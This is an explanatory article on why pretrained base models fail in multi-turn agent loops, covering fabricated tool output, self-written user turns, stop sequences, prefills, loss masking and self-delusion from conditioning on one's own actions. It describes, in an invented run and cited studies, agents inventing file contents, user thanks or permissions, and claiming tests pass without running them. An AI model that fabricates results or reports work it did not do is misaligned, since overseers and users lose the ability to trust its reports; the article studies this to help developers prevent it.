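# How untuned base models fail in multi-turn agent loops

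## What is a base model, and what happens when it is put in an agent loop?

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to continue text from a large collection of documents. It has not been separately trained to follow instructions, hold a conversation or use tools. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by issuing a command to software, reading the result and issuing the next command. Most agents run on models that have been trained further for this purpose. Researchers and developers sometimes use a base model instead, and it fails in a few recognisable ways. It may write the tool's output or the user's next message itself, continue past the point where it should stop, repeat itself, or stop writing as the agent.

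### Text in, text out

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole document is the product of these predictions:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights so that this formula gives real documents a high probability. To generate text, a program samples one token from the model's prediction, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

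Hugging Face's course page *Chat Templates* gives the example of a base model continuing the words "The weather today is". The model might add "sunny and warm", or anything else that plausibly follows. Nothing in the procedure marks the opening words as a request and the rest as a reply. If the opening is a question, the model could continue with an answer or with a second question, because many documents are lists of questions.

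Generation stops when the model produces an end-of-text token, which marks the end of a document in training, or when the surrounding program cuts it off. According to the documentation for Meta's *Llama 3.1*, a model family from 2024, only the base models generate this token. A base model has no comparable signal that its turn is over and someone else writes next.

### What post-training adds

A post-trained model is a base model that a developer has trained further to follow instructions, converse or act as an agent. Like a base model, it still continues a sequence of tokens by predicting the next one. *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's Transformers software library, calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. The further training changes the kind of text the model has learned to continue, and three features of that text matter for agents.

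The first is a set of role markers. The developer writes each training conversation as a series of messages, and a marker in front of each message shows whether it comes from the system (standing instructions), the user or the assistant. The choice of markers is a convention that varies between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong ones make such models drastically worse. If the prompt lacks the marker that opens the assistant's message, even a chat model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. So chat models can take over the user's turn too, although post-training suppresses this when the prompt has the expected form.

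Post-training also teaches a model to end its turn. According to Meta, the post-trained Llama 3.1 models have two tokens for stopping. One ends the turn, when the model has finished responding to the user's message. The other ends only the message, when the model has written a tool call and needs the result before it can continue. The program running the model then executes the call.

Tool calls also have their own format. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes three pairs of special tokens that Gemma 4 models were trained on. One pair encloses the definition of a tool, another the model's request to use it, and the third the result. The model stops after the request, the application runs the tool and appends the result, and the model then continues. Llama 3.1 has a separate role for tool results, so text from a tool never appears under the assistant's marker.

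A base model has only a completion interface, which takes in plain text and returns a continuation. A developer can paste chat markers into the prompt, but the model may have seen few examples of what they mean. In *Before They Can Solve*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) had to build a bridge so that base models could operate a coding agent. The bridge rewrites each of the agent's requests as a transcript with ordinary text labels such as "Tool Result:", sends it to the model for completion, and converts the continuation back into the form the agent software expects.

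### The agent loop

The program around the model is the scaffold, or harness. It does everything except write the text:

1. The scaffold builds a prompt from the task, a description of the tools, and the record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model continues the prompt with an action, often after some written reasoning.
3. The scaffold halts generation once the action is complete. Its parser, the part that reads the model's text, extracts the command.
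4. The scaffold runs the command. Whatever comes back, such as a file's contents, a search result or an error message, is the observation.
5. The scaffold adds the observation to the record and returns to the first step, until the model issues a finishing action or the run hits a limit.

The complete record of one attempt is a trajectory.

The best-known format for such a record comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step t, the model receives the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains every observation and action so far, and chooses the next action aₜ. The paper's change was to let the model write free text, called a thought, as well as commands. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. It only adds to the context from which the model writes its next step. A ReAct trajectory repeats the sequence thought, action, observation.

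One of their examples is a question about the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends. The three tools search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase within the page, and submit the answer. The first thought is a plan to find the area and then its elevation. The first action searches for the orogeny, and the observation is the opening of its page, which doesn't mention an eastern sector. The next thought records this, and the next action looks up "eastern sector". The resulting observation is a passage saying that the sector extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" is ambiguous, but a narrower search returns a range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the final action submits it.

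People wrote that trajectory by hand. Yao and colleagues put it in a prompt with five others, added a new question, and had PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, continue the text without any change to its weights. They used three examples for a fact-checking test, two for a text game set in a household, and one for a simulated online shop. In the household game, where a task can take an expert more than 50 steps, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. In the shop, ReAct met every requirement in 40% of cases, against 30.1% without thoughts. On the multi-step Wikipedia questions, it got 27.4% right, slightly fewer than the 29.4% PaLM got when it wrote out its reasoning without using tools.

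Base models have worked in agent loops since 2022, with finished examples in the prompt and a very small set of commands. Model size also mattered. When Yao and colleagues prompted the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM with the same Wikipedia questions, ReAct did worst of the four prompting methods they compared. Fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories made it the best of the four. The smaller models evidently could not learn both reasoning and tool use from a few examples, but could learn them from a modest amount of training.

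Observations appear in the prompt as ordinary text, distinguished from thoughts and actions only by a label. A prompt with six complete trajectories includes the tool's replies, so the model can continue with a made-up reply as easily as with a command. This is why LangChain's *create_react_agent*, a widely available implementation of the method, stops generation by default at the string "Observation:".

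### An invented run

The run below is invented and condenses into twelve lines what a real model might spread over several pages. The scaffold supplies only line 1, with no example steps, which is called a cold start. It allows a long output and does not stop generation after an action, so the model writes everything from line 2 on in one continuation.

| Line | Kind of line | Text | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
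| 1 | Task | `mean()` in `stats.py` crashes on an empty list. Make it return 0. | |
| 2 | Thought | I should look at the function first. | |
| 3 | Action | `cat stats.py` | |
| 4 | Observation | `def mean(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)` | Writes the tool's output |
| 5 | Thought | The length is zero for an empty list. A check before the division fixes it. | |
| 6 | User's message | Great, that works now, thanks! | Takes over the user's turn |
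| 7 | Task | `median()` in `stats.py` is wrong for lists of even length. | Misses the point at which to stop |
| 8 | Thought | Thank you for the report. We maintainers could not reproduce this. Which version are you on? | Loses its role |
| 9 | Action | `cat stats.py` | |
| 10 | Observation | `def mean(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)` | |
| 11 | Action | `cat stats.py` | Repeats itself |
| 12 | Observation | `def mean(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)` | |

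Lines 2 and 3 are what a competent agent would write. `cat` prints a file, and reading the function is a sensible first step. The model should have stopped there so that the scaffold could run the command. Instead, it wrote a believable, perhaps even correct, version of the file in line 4. No command has run, so the repository is still unchanged at line 12, despite the thanks in line 6 for a repair.

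By line 7 the model has passed two stopping points: the end of its turn after line 3 and the apparent end of the task after line 6. Line 8 is labeled as a thought but reads like a project maintainer answering a bug report. This kind of change is usually called role drift. It tends to be gradual in long runs, but here it happens in one line. From line 9 the model repeatedly requests and "receives" the same file, and it could continue until it reaches the output limit.

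The text is plausible as a document, since logs of debugging sessions contain program output, and people in issue trackers say thank you and then report the next bug. But only the first command is usable in an agent loop, because the model invented everything after it. How much harm the invented text does depends partly on the parser. A parser that takes the first command and discards the rest would run `cat stats.py`, append the real file and give the model another turn. A parser that requires exactly one action would reject the whole output, and the attempt might score zero even though the model's first command was right.

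Researchers have observed parts of this run in real models. Yu and colleagues found base models fabricating tool results and user turns. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, a 2026 study from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Qin, Huang and colleagues found models that kept repeating the same action. They also found the opposite of a missed stop, in which models submitted their work before changing any files. It is harder to tell what such a run reveals about the model. A scaffold that halted generation after line 3 would have prevented every later line of this run, but the model might still have failed to repair the real file after seeing it.

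### How untuned is "untuned"?

PaLM's developers had finished training it before Yao and colleagues published the ReAct format. The line between a base model and a post-trained one has blurred since. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a test of base models' potential as agents, describes a growing trend of putting agent data into pretraining. The Tencent group pretrained its own 30-billion-parameter model in five stages, with instruction data from the second stage and agent trajectories from the third. The result is still a base model in the usual sense, since it had no separate post-training, but it was trained on many records of agents at work.

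Yu and colleagues found what looks like a consequence when they ran six base models from a cold start on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. A repair counts if it passes the project's own tests. The scores below are the percentage of bugs each model repaired in a single attempt, before and after post-training.

| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | 80.6 |
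| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0 | 38.8 |

Qwen3.5 has the highest base score but comes fourth after post-training, which suggests that the base scores don't measure programming skill. Yu and colleagues think it more plausible that the Qwen base model was already familiar with text in an agent format. This is an inference from the ranking, but the five zeros make it persuasive, because it is hard to believe that the base model behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro knew less about code than the smaller Qwen. "Untuned" is therefore best read as a matter of degree, and a finding about one base model may not apply to another of the same size and year. Outsiders often cannot tell how much agent data a model has seen.

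### Why anyone runs base models this way

A developer who wants a working agent will post-train the model first, and the reason to test it before then is mostly money. Post-training a model for agent work takes a lot of computing and engineering, and the developer has to choose a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) before seeing the result. The usual tests for base models vary in how well they predict that result. Yu and colleagues ranked ten base models on several coding tests and compared each ranking with how the post-trained versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, ranged from 0.83 for RepoBench, which asks for the next line of code in a large project, to −0.39 for HumanEval, which asks for single short functions. These figures are rough because they come from ten models with ten different post-training recipes,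 but a test whose correlation can come out negative is a poor basis for an expensive choice. MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, is not much better. In *APTBench*, six models with nearly equal MMLU scores differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after their developers had tuned them.

The other use is to follow a model during pretraining, while the developer can still change the mix of data. Qin, Huang and colleagues object to giving each checkpoint a little agent training before testing it, because this adds cost and changes the model being tested. They prefer to run the checkpoint as it is and see from the trajectory whether it explores the code, edits files, runs tests and recovers from a failed attempt, none of which a multiple-choice score shows. *APTBench*, a 2025 paper that shares several authors with theirs, treated full agent runs with base models as infeasible, but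 a year later Qin, Huang and colleagues carried out such runs using scaffolds adapted to text continuation.

The same early look could matter for hazardous abilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws without human help. A developer would want to know about these before the training run ends, while there is time to prepare safeguards or restrict access to the weights. Neither the NVIDIA nor the Tencent study tested for them; both used tasks such as repairing software, working at a command line and researching questions on the web. Missing a hazardous ability could do more harm than underrating a checkpoint's coding ability, which may lead a developer to post-train the wrong checkpoint and lose money. A developer who treats a zero from a cold start as proof that a dangerous ability is absent could be badly wrong, since the DeepSeek-V4-Pro base model scored zero on a set of bugs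 and its post-trained version repairs four in five of them.

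## Why does a base model write the tool's output and the user's next message?

In a base model's training documents, output usually follows a command, and another question or comment follows a reply. Pretraining taught the model to predict all of this text, whoever produced it. An agent loop needs the model to write only the thoughts and commands, but nothing in pretraining taught it to stop and let the tool or user supply the rest.

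### Predicting both sides of a transcript

A training document that records a person working at a command line contains commands, the computer's output and perhaps some remarks. The training procedure treats every token the same way, whether a person or a machine produced it. Labels or prompt symbols may show who produced what, but the model learns to predict these like any other text. The model wrote none of the document, so no part of it counts as the model's own.

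The notation that Yao and colleagues used for ReAct helps here. If cₜ is the context up to the latest observation, the probability that the transcript continues with the action aₜ and then the observation oₜ₊₁ is

p(aₜ, oₜ₊₁ | cₜ) = p(aₜ | cₜ) × p(oₜ₊₁ | cₜ, aₜ)

A base model uses the same weights to predict which command comes next and what that command returns. An agent loop needs only the first prediction, because the scaffold can run the command and get the real result. If nothing stops generation after the command, the model goes on to sample a result from its own prediction, producing a fabricated observation.

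The ability to predict a tool's output leads to this failure, but it can also help an agent choose better commands. When Yu and colleagues compared coding tests for base models, one of the better predictors of later agent performance was CRUXEval-O, in which the model predicts the output of a short program. Its rank correlation with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified was 0.76, though across only ten models. A developer would therefore not want to train this ability away, and the scaffold only has to keep the model's guesses out of the record of what happened.

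What the model writes after a command also depends on the kind of document the prompt resembles. A shell script lists one command after another without any output, and a tutorial might follow a command with an explanation. Worked examples in the prompt make the model very likely to write a result next, and a description of the format can have the same effect without examples. LangChain's sample template lists lines for the thought, the action, its input and the observation, with a note that the sequence can repeat. This describes a document in which an observation follows every action, so a model that treats the template as text to continue may write the observation itself.

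*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes two steps for turning a language model into a dialogue agent. A developer embeds the model in a system that alternates its text with the user's, and supplies an opening prompt written like the script of a play. On this account, the surrounding system handles the turn-taking, and without it the model could write the user's lines as well as its own.

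### How often it happens

Few researchers have counted these failures in base models. The most detailed figures come from an appendix where Yu and colleagues explain how they got base models to operate a coding agent at all. They took transcripts of successful repairs by stronger models, cut each one off just before the decisive edit, and had a base model continue from there. The prompt ended with the header "Assistant (tool call):", so the base model should have written a tool call next.

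Even with a header stating whose turn it was and what kind of text should follow, one base model continued with prose instead in 47.9% of generations. Of those, 56% fabricated a tool result or a user turn, which is about 27% of all generations. The problem can therefore be severe, but figures from a single model don't show how common it is across base models.

Yu and colleagues also tried adding a final line of instruction, which they call a steer. Under the label "System:", they told the model that the investigation was complete and asked for exactly one action that edits the existing source code. Without the steer, base models tended to keep exploring or to write a script that reproduced the bug. The steer did not solve the formatting problem. Of the generations that still contained no usable action, 79% repeated the steer as another "System:" block.

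This echo has the same cause as a fabricated tool result. A post-trained model has learned to act on text in the system role, but a base model treats the steer as evidence of what the document contains, and a document with one such line may well contain another. When the steer came after the header instead of before it, only 12% of generations contained an action that the parser could read, probably because the steer separated the header from the action that the header was meant to introduce.

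### Starting the action for the model

A prefill worked better: the scaffold writes the opening characters of the action, so that the model's first token falls inside it. For an agent that expects tool calls as a list in JSON, a common data format, Yu and colleagues added `[{"` after the header. These characters open a list, an object within the list, and a quoted name within the object. "Tool Result:" is a plausible line in a transcript but a very unlikely continuation of those three characters. The scaffold puts them back in front of the model's text before parsing, so the parser receives a complete action. For another agent, which reads its commands from a fenced block of text, the prefill was the opening of that block.

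They compared prompts with and without the prefill on eight transcripts from DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, with 48 generations in each condition.

| Outcome | Without prefill | With prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Contained an action the parser could read | 27% | 50% |
| Edited the repository | 10% | 27% |
| Echoed the steer | 19% | 8% |

The counts are small, with edits rising from about 5 generations to 13, and generations that continue the same transcript are not independent. All three changes go in the expected direction, and the mechanism is easy to see, but the exact rates are less trustworthy. If 73% of generations failed to parse without the prefill, and 79% of those were echoes, about 58% of all generations should have echoed the steer. The table shows 19%, so the 79% must come from a different batch, and the rates evidently vary a good deal between batches.

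Half the generations still failed with the prefill. The prefill sets only the first few characters, so the model can break the format later or reach the output limit before it finishes the command.

A prefill also leaves the model no room to reason before it acts, and Yao and colleagues had found that written thoughts helped in several tasks. Yu and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the model wrote a short plan before the action. The share of generations with a readable action fell from 56% to 38%. They attribute the drop to the plan giving the model more transcript, which it continued instead of acting.

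Reasoning does not always have this effect on a base model. In the scaffold of Qin and colleagues, each step begins at a "Thinking" heading, and the model writes its thought and its command in one continuation. The prompt's pattern may explain the difference. Every earlier step in their prompt has a thought followed by a command, so a command is the most likely text after a new thought. When a plan is inserted at a single point, the prompt contains less evidence of what should follow it. Neither group tested this explanation.

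### How a stop sequence works

A stop sequence is a string that makes the scaffold halt generation as soon as the model produces it. The documentation for LangChain's ReAct agent gives the default as "Observation:", but the code uses a newline followed by "Observation" with no colon.

Suppose a model working on the `mean()` bug from the invented run has just written a thought. It now has to name a tool and write the tool's input. The table shows the text as it arrives and how much of the stop sequence has appeared so far.

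| Text the model adds | Characters matched | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| `Action: shell` | 0 | Keeps the text |
| (newline) | 1 | Continues, since this could be the start of the stop sequence |
| `A` | 0 | Starts counting again, since the second character should have been `O` |
| `ction Input: cat stats.py` | 0 | Keeps the text |
| (newline) | 1 | Continues |
| `O` | 2 | Continues |
| `bservatio` | 11 | Continues |
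| `n` | 12 | Halts generation and removes the stop sequence |

The parser now reads the tool's name and the command. The scaffold runs `cat stats.py`, writes the "Observation:" label itself, adds the real contents of the file and asks the model for its next thought. A real program receives tokens rather than single characters, and a token may hold several letters or a whole word, so the program checks the accumulated text after each token and discards any extra text that arrived in the same token as the end of the stop string.

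The stop string starts with a newline, so a thought that mentions "Observation" in the middle of a line does not halt the model. It has no colon, so variants such as "Observation 3:" also trigger the stop.

The stop sequence doesn't change the model's predictions. After a command, the model still starts to write a fabricated observation, and the scaffold treats the observation label as the end of the action. If the model writes something else first, such as a second command or a comment, generation continues until the label appears or the output reaches its limit.

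Qin and colleagues stop generation earlier. Their format encloses each command in a pair of tags, and generation halts at the closing tag, before the model has written any part of an observation. The label the model would have given the result therefore doesn't matter. This works only if the model closes the tag, which their prompt encourages by showing several steps with closed tags.

How much an agent needs stop sequences depends on its format. Yu and colleagues call stop sequences "load-bearing" for the agent that reads commands from fenced text, but turned them off for the agent that uses JSON tool calls. A program can find the end of a JSON list by matching its brackets and ignore whatever comes after, which is probably why the JSON agent didn't need them.

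### What a stop sequence cannot do

A stop sequence matches exact characters, so it doesn't stop generation when the model writes a different label. With LangChain's default string, the model could write "Output:", lowercase "observation:", or a bold "Observation" with asterisks in front. It could also put the result directly below the command with no label, as a real terminal does. If the parser doesn't remove the invented result, it stays in the record, and the model reads it at the next step as real tool output.

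Adding more stop sequences catches more variants but makes one more likely to appear in legitimate work. Suppose an agent has to rewrite a file in a software library for building agents, and the file contains the line `ObservationType = str`. When the agent writes out the new file as part of its action, a stop sequence matching `Observation` halts generation at the start of that line, leaving the scaffold with half a file. A strict parser would reject the action because it has no proper ending, but a lenient one might save the half file over the original. A closing tag is a safer stop sequence because it rarely occurs in ordinary code, though an agent writing documentation for its own command format could still produce one.

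A stop sequence also cannot make a model issue a command. In the test by Yu and colleagues, about 27% of one model's generations were prose containing a fabricated tool result or user turn. Stops at "Tool Result:" and "User:" would have removed the fabricated turn, but the remaining prose would have contained no command for the scaffold to run. A base model therefore usually needs a prefill or worked examples as well.

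Some fabrications have no label to match. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) includes conversations between Gopher, DeepMind's base model with 280 billion parameters, and its developers. In one, a person asks about the history of Prague Castle. The model replies that it isn't sure it has learned this and offers to look it up. The person accepts, and the next reply gives a founding date and names the kings who expanded the castle. Gopher had no search tool, so, as Rae and colleagues point out, it was not looking anything up.

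The model described the invented search in ordinary sentences within its own turn, so no string marked where the fabrication began. The equivalent in an agent loop would be the model writing in a thought that all tests pass when it has not run any. A scaffold could detect this only by comparing the model's claims with the record of commands actually run.

### Writing the user's next message

Developers saw base models write the user's next message before they built agent loops, because the first chatbots based on large language models were base models with a scripted prompt. For Gopher, Rae and colleagues wrote a prompt of roughly 800 tokens that described a knowledgeable and polite assistant and gave a sample conversation, with each message labeled "User:" or "Gopher:". They added the real user's message, then the label "Gopher:", and let the model continue. When the model wrote a blank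 line followed by "User:", they treated its turn as finished and cut the text off. The program therefore relied on the model starting to write the user's next message.

A coding assistant described in *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) worked in much the same way. Its prompt was a script with two characters, the user and the assistant. The program added one turn at a time, and the model generated text until it reached a stop sequence or the maximum length.

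Unlike an invented tool result, an invented user message in an agent loop may change the task or give permission for something the real user never approved. The scaffold can check a made-up file listing by running the command, but no command will show that a made-up user message is false. Since the scaffold can detect when the user has really written something, it can protect against this by never accepting text from the model under the user's label.

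### Is a base model good at writing as the user?

A model that readily writes the user's turn may not write it well. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to play the user, so that developers can test chatbots without recruiting people. They used about 344,000 real conversations and taught the models to write the user's messages, instead of the assistant's replies as in ordinary chat training, given a short summary of what the user wanted. They trained one version from a base model and another from the instruction-tuned model of the same family, then compared the two. The results for the 8-billion-parameter models were as follows.

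| Measure | Trained from instruction-tuned model | Trained from base model | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 89.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the summary (lower is better) | 8.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation at the right point | 57.0 | 63.5 | – |
| Human-written, according to an AI-text detector | 56.5 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 95.5 | 94.0 | – |
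| Keeping to the user's original goal | 97.8 | 94.7 | – |

The version trained from the base model wrote more like a real person and was better at ending a conversation, but the version trained from the instruction-tuned model was slightly better at keeping to its role and goal. Naous and colleagues conclude that base models are "neutral, general-purpose models" that a developer can train to write either side of a conversation. They suggest that instruction-tuned models start out writing less like real users because much of their training text is synthetic and written in the style of an assistant.

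This advantage appeared only after training. Before that, the base models were worse than the instruction-tuned models at predicting what real users wrote. Perplexity, the usual measure, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. With the summary in the prompt, the untrained 8-billion-parameter base model had a perplexity of 48.1 on real user messages, compared with 21.4 for the instruction-tuned model. The user model trained from the base model reached 4.3. Part of the gap may come from the chat format, which a base model has rarely seen. Either way, a base model that writes the user's turn is unlikely to predict well what the user would have said.

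Post-trained models have trouble playing the user for another reason. Naous and colleagues tested whether a simulated user would slip into acting as the assistant. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A good simulator should not give one. GPT-4o, instructed to play a user, stayed in the role in only 39% of cases, compared with 94% for the 8-billion-parameter user model.

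Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) removed the instructions in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*. They had a post-trained model answer a question, added the marker that opens a user's turn, and had the same model continue. Another model then classified whether the new message was a genuine follow-up, meaning one that responded to something in the conversation. Its classifications matched human reviewers' in about 90% of cases.

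They tested 11 models. When a model always chose its most probable token, it almost never wrote a genuine follow-up to a school mathematics problem. The largest model in the Qwen3.5 family solved 96.8% of the problems and wrote a genuine follow-up to 0.8% of its answers. Five of the eight Qwen3.5 models wrote none. Most of the failures fell into a pattern that differed by family:

- Qwen3.5 models repeated the original question in 78.5% of cases.
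- The gpt-oss models, from OpenAI, restated the assistant's answer in 70.2%.
- GLM-4.7 wrote planning notes in the style of an assistant in 43.0%.

With random sampling, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of genuine follow-ups on the mathematics problems rose from zero to 22%, while gpt-oss-120b's stayed at 0.1%. Some models can therefore produce a reasonable user message, but it isn't their most likely one. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the last part of the assistant's answer, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 1% to 55%, often because the obvious next message was a request to finish the answer.

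The results don't show that post-training destroys the ability to write as a user, because Shekkizhar and colleagues did not run the test on base models for comparison. They also consider a simpler explanation. If most of a model's training conversations had one question and one answer, the most likely text after a user marker is a question, and repeating the one in the prompt is a reasonable guess. The rates were in fact much higher, between 19% and 48%, when the models continued real conversations that already had several turns. The chat format alone can't explain the results, because the Qwen3.5 models share one format and their rates ranged from 0% to 13.1%.

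### What post-training changes

Post-training on conversations or agent records usually begins with the same kind of prediction as pretraining. The difference lies in which tokens count. The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, can be written as

L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

In pretraining, the loss mask mₜ is 1 for every token. In post-training, developers often mask the loss by setting mₜ to 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for everything else. The model still reads the user's messages and the tool results as context, but its errors in predicting them no longer affect its weights. This is the first time training distinguishes the model's own text from text that comes from users and tools.

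Training on the end-of-turn token, rather than the loss mask, is mostly what stops the model from fabricating tool results. In an agent record with a thought, a command, an end-of-turn token and then a tool result, the end-of-turn token belongs to the assistant, so it counts toward the loss. Training therefore raises its probability right after the command. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, the probability that the model starts writing a result there has to fall.

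Including the tool results in the loss would not undo this. The model would also learn to predict results, but it would still produce the end-of-turn token first, and the scaffold would stop generation there. Excluding the end-of-turn token from the loss would be much worse, because the model would learn to write good commands but get no training in stopping after them. It could then continue into the result, as a base model does.

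The mask leaves the model's predictions of user and tool text without direct training, but they can still change because the same weights produce all of the text. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 multi-turn conversations, computing the loss only on the assistant's tokens. On a test of instruction following, the rate at which the model produced genuine user follow-ups still rose from 1% to 48%. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 62.9% to 40.3%, which suggests that training on such a narrow set of examples also harmed other abilities. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for how well whole conversations go, reached a follow-up rate of only 10% but kept its accuracy on mathematics.

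That experiment started from a model that had already been post-trained, so it doesn't show what the first round of post-training does to a base model. Running the same test on a base model and its post-trained version, with the same conversations and plain-text labels, would show whether post-training weakens the prediction of the user's turn or mainly teaches the model to stop before it.

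## Why does a base model treat its own actions as evidence?

Stopping generation after each command keeps invented tool output out of the transcript, but the model's own commands remain and can also mislead it. In pretraining documents, a person's actions often reveal something the document doesn't state. If a developer reads a vague bug report and goes straight to `cache.py`, the fault is probably there, because developers tend to know their own projects. If a base model continues a transcript with the same report and picks `cache.py` more or less at random, the transcript shows the same action, so the model predicts that the fault is in `cache.py`, even though its choice had nothing to do with where the fault is.

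*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this mistake a self-delusion. Even a model that predicted the developer's record perfectly would make it when writing the developer's part itself.

### Conditioning and intervention

The argument depends on the difference between conditioning on a variable and intervening on it. Conditioning means observing the variable's value and updating beliefs about everything connected with it. Intervening means setting the value from outside, which cuts its link to whatever normally determines it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the example of an espresso machine's pressure gauge. If a working gauge reads zero, that is good evidence that the boiler is empty. But someone who breaks the gauge and forces it to zero learns nothing about the boiler from that reading.

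Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. After conditioning on the action, the probability of θ is

p(θ | a, o) = p(θ) p(a | θ) p(o | θ, a) / Σ p(θ′) p(a | θ′) p(o | θ′, a)

where the sum runs over every possible value θ′ of the hidden fact. After an intervention, written do(a), it is

p(θ | do(a), o) = p(θ) p(o | θ, a) / Σ p(θ′) p(o | θ′, a)

The formulas differ only in the term p(a | θ), the probability that the expert takes action a when the hidden fact is θ. This term belongs in the calculation when the expert chose the action, because the expert knew θ, but it should drop out when the model sampled the action without knowing θ. The resulting observation is evidence about θ in both cases, so an agent can learn from it, but not from the fact that it chose the action.

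A language model doesn't calculate either formula explicitly. Pretraining pushes its predictions toward the conditioning formula because the people who wrote the documents also chose the actions in them. In an agent loop, the model predicts the same way, even though it sampled the actions itself.

### Two boxes

In Ortega and colleagues' example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and opens a box. A model learns from a record of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the record doesn't show where the prize is before the box is opened. The original expert is always right, but this version uses one who is right 90% of the time, to avoid dividing by zero when the model opens a box and finds a frog.

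Across many games, the expert opens box 1 half the time, so a model that samples the expert's next action picks a box at random. Say it picks box 1. Conditioning on that choice gives

p(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The right answer is 0.5, because a random pick provides no information about the prize. If the expert had opened the box, 0.9 would have been correct.

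What happens next depends on how much the observation reveals. If the agent sees the contents clearly, the observation rules out one of the two locations, and the probability goes to 0 or 1. The false evidence no longer matters. But suppose the agent gets only a glimpse, which is right 75% of the time, and it looks like a frog. The probability that the prize is in box 1 should now be 0.25. The model instead arrives at

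(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75

The choice multiplied the odds for box 1 by nine, and the glimpse divided them by three. If the model chooses again, it is more likely to pick box 1, and each new pick of that box multiplies the odds by nine again. This assumes that the expert in the record chose each round without looking at earlier glimpses. The table follows a run in which the model picks box 1 three times and sees what looks like a frog each time.

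| Stage | Model's probability for box 1 | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| First glimpse | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second choice | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Second glimpse | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Third choice | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Third glimpse | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The model is more confident in box 1 after three real observations against it than it was after its first pick. A stop sequence would not have helped, because it ensures that the observations are real, and in this run they already were. The false evidence comes from the model's own picks, which the scaffold has to keep in the record for the agent to know what it has already done.

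Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer version with five slot-machine arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model's training record chose the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A pull that pays nothing therefore still doubles the odds that the chosen arm is the best, compared with any other arm, because the choice multiplies those odds by six and the missing reward divides them by three. The researchers ran the model three times for 20 rounds, with real rewards throughout, and two of the runs settled on a wrong arm. In one, the model chose arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and collected five rewards. When the researchers treated past choices as interventions, all three runs ended up mostly on the best arm. Three runs are a small sample, but the arithmetic explains why the model can settle on a wrong arm.

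The effect on a real agent depends on how much the expert knew that the agent doesn't. If the bug report includes an error message that names the faulty file, nothing important is hidden, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains for this reason. It would also be small if the people in the training documents were mostly guessing, since their actions would reveal little. The risk is probably greatest with text such as a project's commit history, which records what experienced developers changed but often not how they found the problem.

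One proposed remedy is to let the model act during training, then have an expert who knows the hidden fact give the action the expert would have taken. The model's own action stays in the context, so the model learns that its actions carry no information about that fact. A fixed collection of documents can't provide this training, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the document no longer shows what would have happened next. More pretraining on the same kind of text therefore doesn't fix the problem.

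### Retraining on the model's own attempts

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that the expert is not always necessary. Suppose the model plays the two-box game a thousand times and a developer records the results. The model's picks are unrelated to where the prize is, so about half of them succeed, and retraining on this record teaches the model to expect a prize half the time. The developer never needs to know which box holds the prize, but the prize's location has to vary from game to game and the recorded results have to be real.

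"Shaking the Foundations: Delusions in Sequence Models for Interaction and Control" calls this failure an auto-suggestive delusion and gives an example from language models. A model asked who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell" if it doesn't know. The context now contains a statement that Maxwell wrote it, and people who write such statements have usually checked, so the model continues as if the authorship were established.

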